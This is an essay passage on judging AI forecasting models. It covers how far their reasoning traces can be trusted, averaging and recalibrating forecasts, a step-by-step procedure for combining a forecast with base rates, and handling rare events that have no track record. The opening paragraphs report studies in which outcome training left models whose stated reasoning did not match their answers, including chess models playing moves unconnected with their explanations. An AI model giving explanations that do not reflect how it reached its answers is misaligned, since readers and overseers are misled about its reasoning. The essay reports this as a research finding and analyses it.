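Coherent reasoning can still be unfaithful, and the evidence on how outcome training affects faithfulness is mixed. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), chess models that had first learned from whole sequences of moves mostly kept faithful reasoning during outcome training, while those that had learned only the best move often came to play moves unconnected with their reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a study in which outcome training improved faithfulness at first but then stopped helping. *On Robustness and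 Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness generally declined in models that answer questions about images.

Developers can also reward the reasoning, with some risk. In *FaithRL* (2026), rewarding individual steps raised the share of steps supported by the evidence from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary outcome training made no meaningful difference. But a step can be supported by the evidence without having influenced the answer. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that adding a reward for faithfulness to one for correctness often reduced both faithfulness and correctness. None of these studies compared the faithfulness of a forecasting model's reasoning traces before and after outcome training. Until a study does, a model's improved record is a reason to place more trust in its forecasts,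 but not in its explanations.

### Averaging and recalibration

Two simple calculations can improve forecasts without any further training. The first is to average several of them. For forecasts *pᵢ* with average *p̄*, and an outcome *y*,

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \text{average of }(p_i - y)^2 - \text{average of }(p_i - \bar p)^2$$

If three forecasters say 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, their squared errors average 0.117. The average of their forecasts, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The difference, 0.027, is the variance of their forecasts. Averaging therefore never does worse than picking a forecaster at random would do on average, and it helps more when the forecasters disagree more.

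Repeated attempts by one model often share the same mistake. If each attempt's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors correlate at *ρ*, the error of an average of *n* attempts has a variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

Averaging ten attempts leaves 91% of a single attempt's error variance if the correlation between their errors is 0.9, and 37% if it is 0.3. The gains in practice vary accordingly. Yuan and colleagues improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 6.6% by averaging ten attempts. Turtel and colleagues took the median of seven attempts by their untrained model, which improved the score by about 3% on Metaculus questions but made it about 2% worse on generated ones. Mantic's best mixture of five forecasts used two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Combining only Gemini and GPT-5 gained little because their predictions were so similar.

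The second calculation is recalibration, which corrects a habit of being too confident or too cautious. A common version works on the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = k\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}$$

Past forecasts and outcomes determine *a* and *k*. With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, a forecast of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). The Good Judgment Project instead made its crowd averages more extreme. If several people each have a different piece of evidence for an event, each is right to be cautious, but someone who had all the evidence would be more confident.

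Recalibration doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so it can't help a forecaster who doesn't know which events are more likely. It can also make forecasts worse if the forecaster's habits change. When Yuan and colleagues applied this kind of correction to GPT-5.1, its Brier score worsened by 1.7%.

### A procedure for using a forecast and its trace

Someone who receives a forecast with a reasoning trace can apply these findings in a fixed order, checking the forecaster's record first and reading the trace later.

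The first thing to check is the forecaster's record on similar questions. In the tournament Karvetski and colleagues studied, past accuracy was the best guide to a forecaster's later accuracy. Such a record is easier to find when a leaderboard reports question types separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute's does. A good general record may not carry over to questions about what would happen if some condition were met, or about AI itself. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (a set of famous mathematics problems) that year. It did, and he sees this as part of a pattern of underestimating AI progress.

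A forecaster's track record takes minutes to look up but much longer to build. If one forecaster's true average Brier score is 0.02 better than another's, and the difference on single questions typically varies by 0.15 around that average, both need to answer about 225 of the same questions before we can be reasonably sure which is better.

The next step is to compare the forecast with a simple rule, such as a base rate or a market price. This usually takes a few minutes and some judgment about which past cases are similar. If the difference is large, the trace should contain a specific fact that could justify it, though the difference alone isn't evidence of a mistake. It deserves more weight if the forecaster has regularly beaten the rule.

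The next step is to ask the question in other ways and check that the answers are consistent. The chance that a candidate wins by at least 5% can't be higher than the chance of winning by at least 1%, so a forecaster who gives 50% for the first and 40% for the second has made a mistake. Such mistakes are common. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 separately about events and their opposites, the two probabilities typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. They also cite earlier research in which more consistent models made more accurate forecasts.

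A consistent set of forecasts can still be wrong. When Yuan and colleagues had an untrained language model reconcile the forecasts, it removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Training on outcomes doesn't reliably remove contradictions. *OpenForecaster*, from the same project as *Curating the Future*, reports that training reduced contradictions between forecasts for paraphrased questions by 33% but increased those between forecasts for questions and their opposites by 46%. Testing a model for contradictions takes a few extra runs. A human expert would need much more time for the same test and might remember the earlier answers.

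The trace becomes useful only at this point, mainly for rejecting bad forecasts, because a poor explanation is more informative than a good one. A reader can check whether the argument fits the number, whether it addresses the question asked, and whether the most important facts are true, which may take a few minutes per fact.

An error in a model's trace isn't always a reason to discard its forecast. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, checked 150 traces on 30 live questions for mistakes such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. Forecasts with errors in their traces picked the right outcome about as often as those without. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the result suggests it is worth correcting an important false fact and rerunning the model before rejecting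 its answer.

Finally, combine the numbers with a formula chosen in advance. One option is a weighted average on the scale of log odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\ln\frac{f}{1-f} + (1-w)\ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

Here *f* is the forecast, *b* is the simple rule's figure and *w* is the weight on the forecast. When past cases are too few to estimate *w*, equal weights are a reasonable start.

Suppose a model gives a government a 30% chance of defaulting this year but also an 80% chance of not defaulting, which implies a 20% chance of default. The average is 25%. If 4% of comparable governments default, the formula with equal weights gives about 11%. That figure may be too low if the model already accounted for the base rate, because the formula then counts it twice. A record of past forecasts would show this, since the best-fitting *w* would be close to 1. The formula should change forecasts little for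 a system that matches superforecasters on similar questions.

The reason for this last step is that formulas combined evidence better than experts did in many studies. The step takes almost no calculation, but it requires the reader not to adjust the answer afterwards, even if the trace is persuasive. Researchers have tested these steps separately, so the gain from combining them is unknown.

### When there is no record

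For rare or distant events, there may be no forecaster with a useful track record. Even with a record, the Brier score hardly helps with rare events. If the true chance is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the forecaster has understated the risk tenfold, but the expected score gets worse by only about 0.00008.

A wider set of past cases can at least limit the plausible range. The chance of a default may be above zero even if none of 50 comparable country-years contained one. A common rule adds one imaginary year with a default and one without, which gives an estimate of 1 in 52, or about 2%. A true rate of 6% would still produce 50 years without a default about 5% of the time, so the evidence is compatible with rates from almost zero to about 6%.

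Consistency tests also work without outcomes. A steady 2% chance each year adds up to about 18% over ten years. A forecaster who gives 2% for next year and 60% for the decade must expect the risk to rise sharply, and should explain in the trace when and why. Some steps towards a distant event may happen soon enough for forecasts of them to be scored. An analyst who expects a debt crisis in ten years can forecast next year's reserves and borrowing costs, though getting those right is only indirect evidence about the crisis.

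Training can also reward the reasoning itself, without using any outcomes. Chai and colleagues did this by rewarding a model for how well it searched, used evidence and justified its probabilities. Its Brier score on 229 ForecastBench questions improved from 0.192 to 0.151 with one training algorithm, but only to 0.176 with another. These questions resolved within weeks, so the result doesn't show that the same standards identify good forecasts decades ahead.

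Simulations can supply outcomes that history doesn't. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tests causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can replay the same position many times, change one thing, and see how often the result changes. A model that forecasts poorly in the game is probably unreliable on harder causal questions, but success in the game may not carry over to real governments.

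If these checks leave a range of 1% to 6%, reporting the range is better than using a detailed story to pick a number within it. Someone deciding whether to insure against the event can then see whether they would make the same decision at 1% and at 6%.
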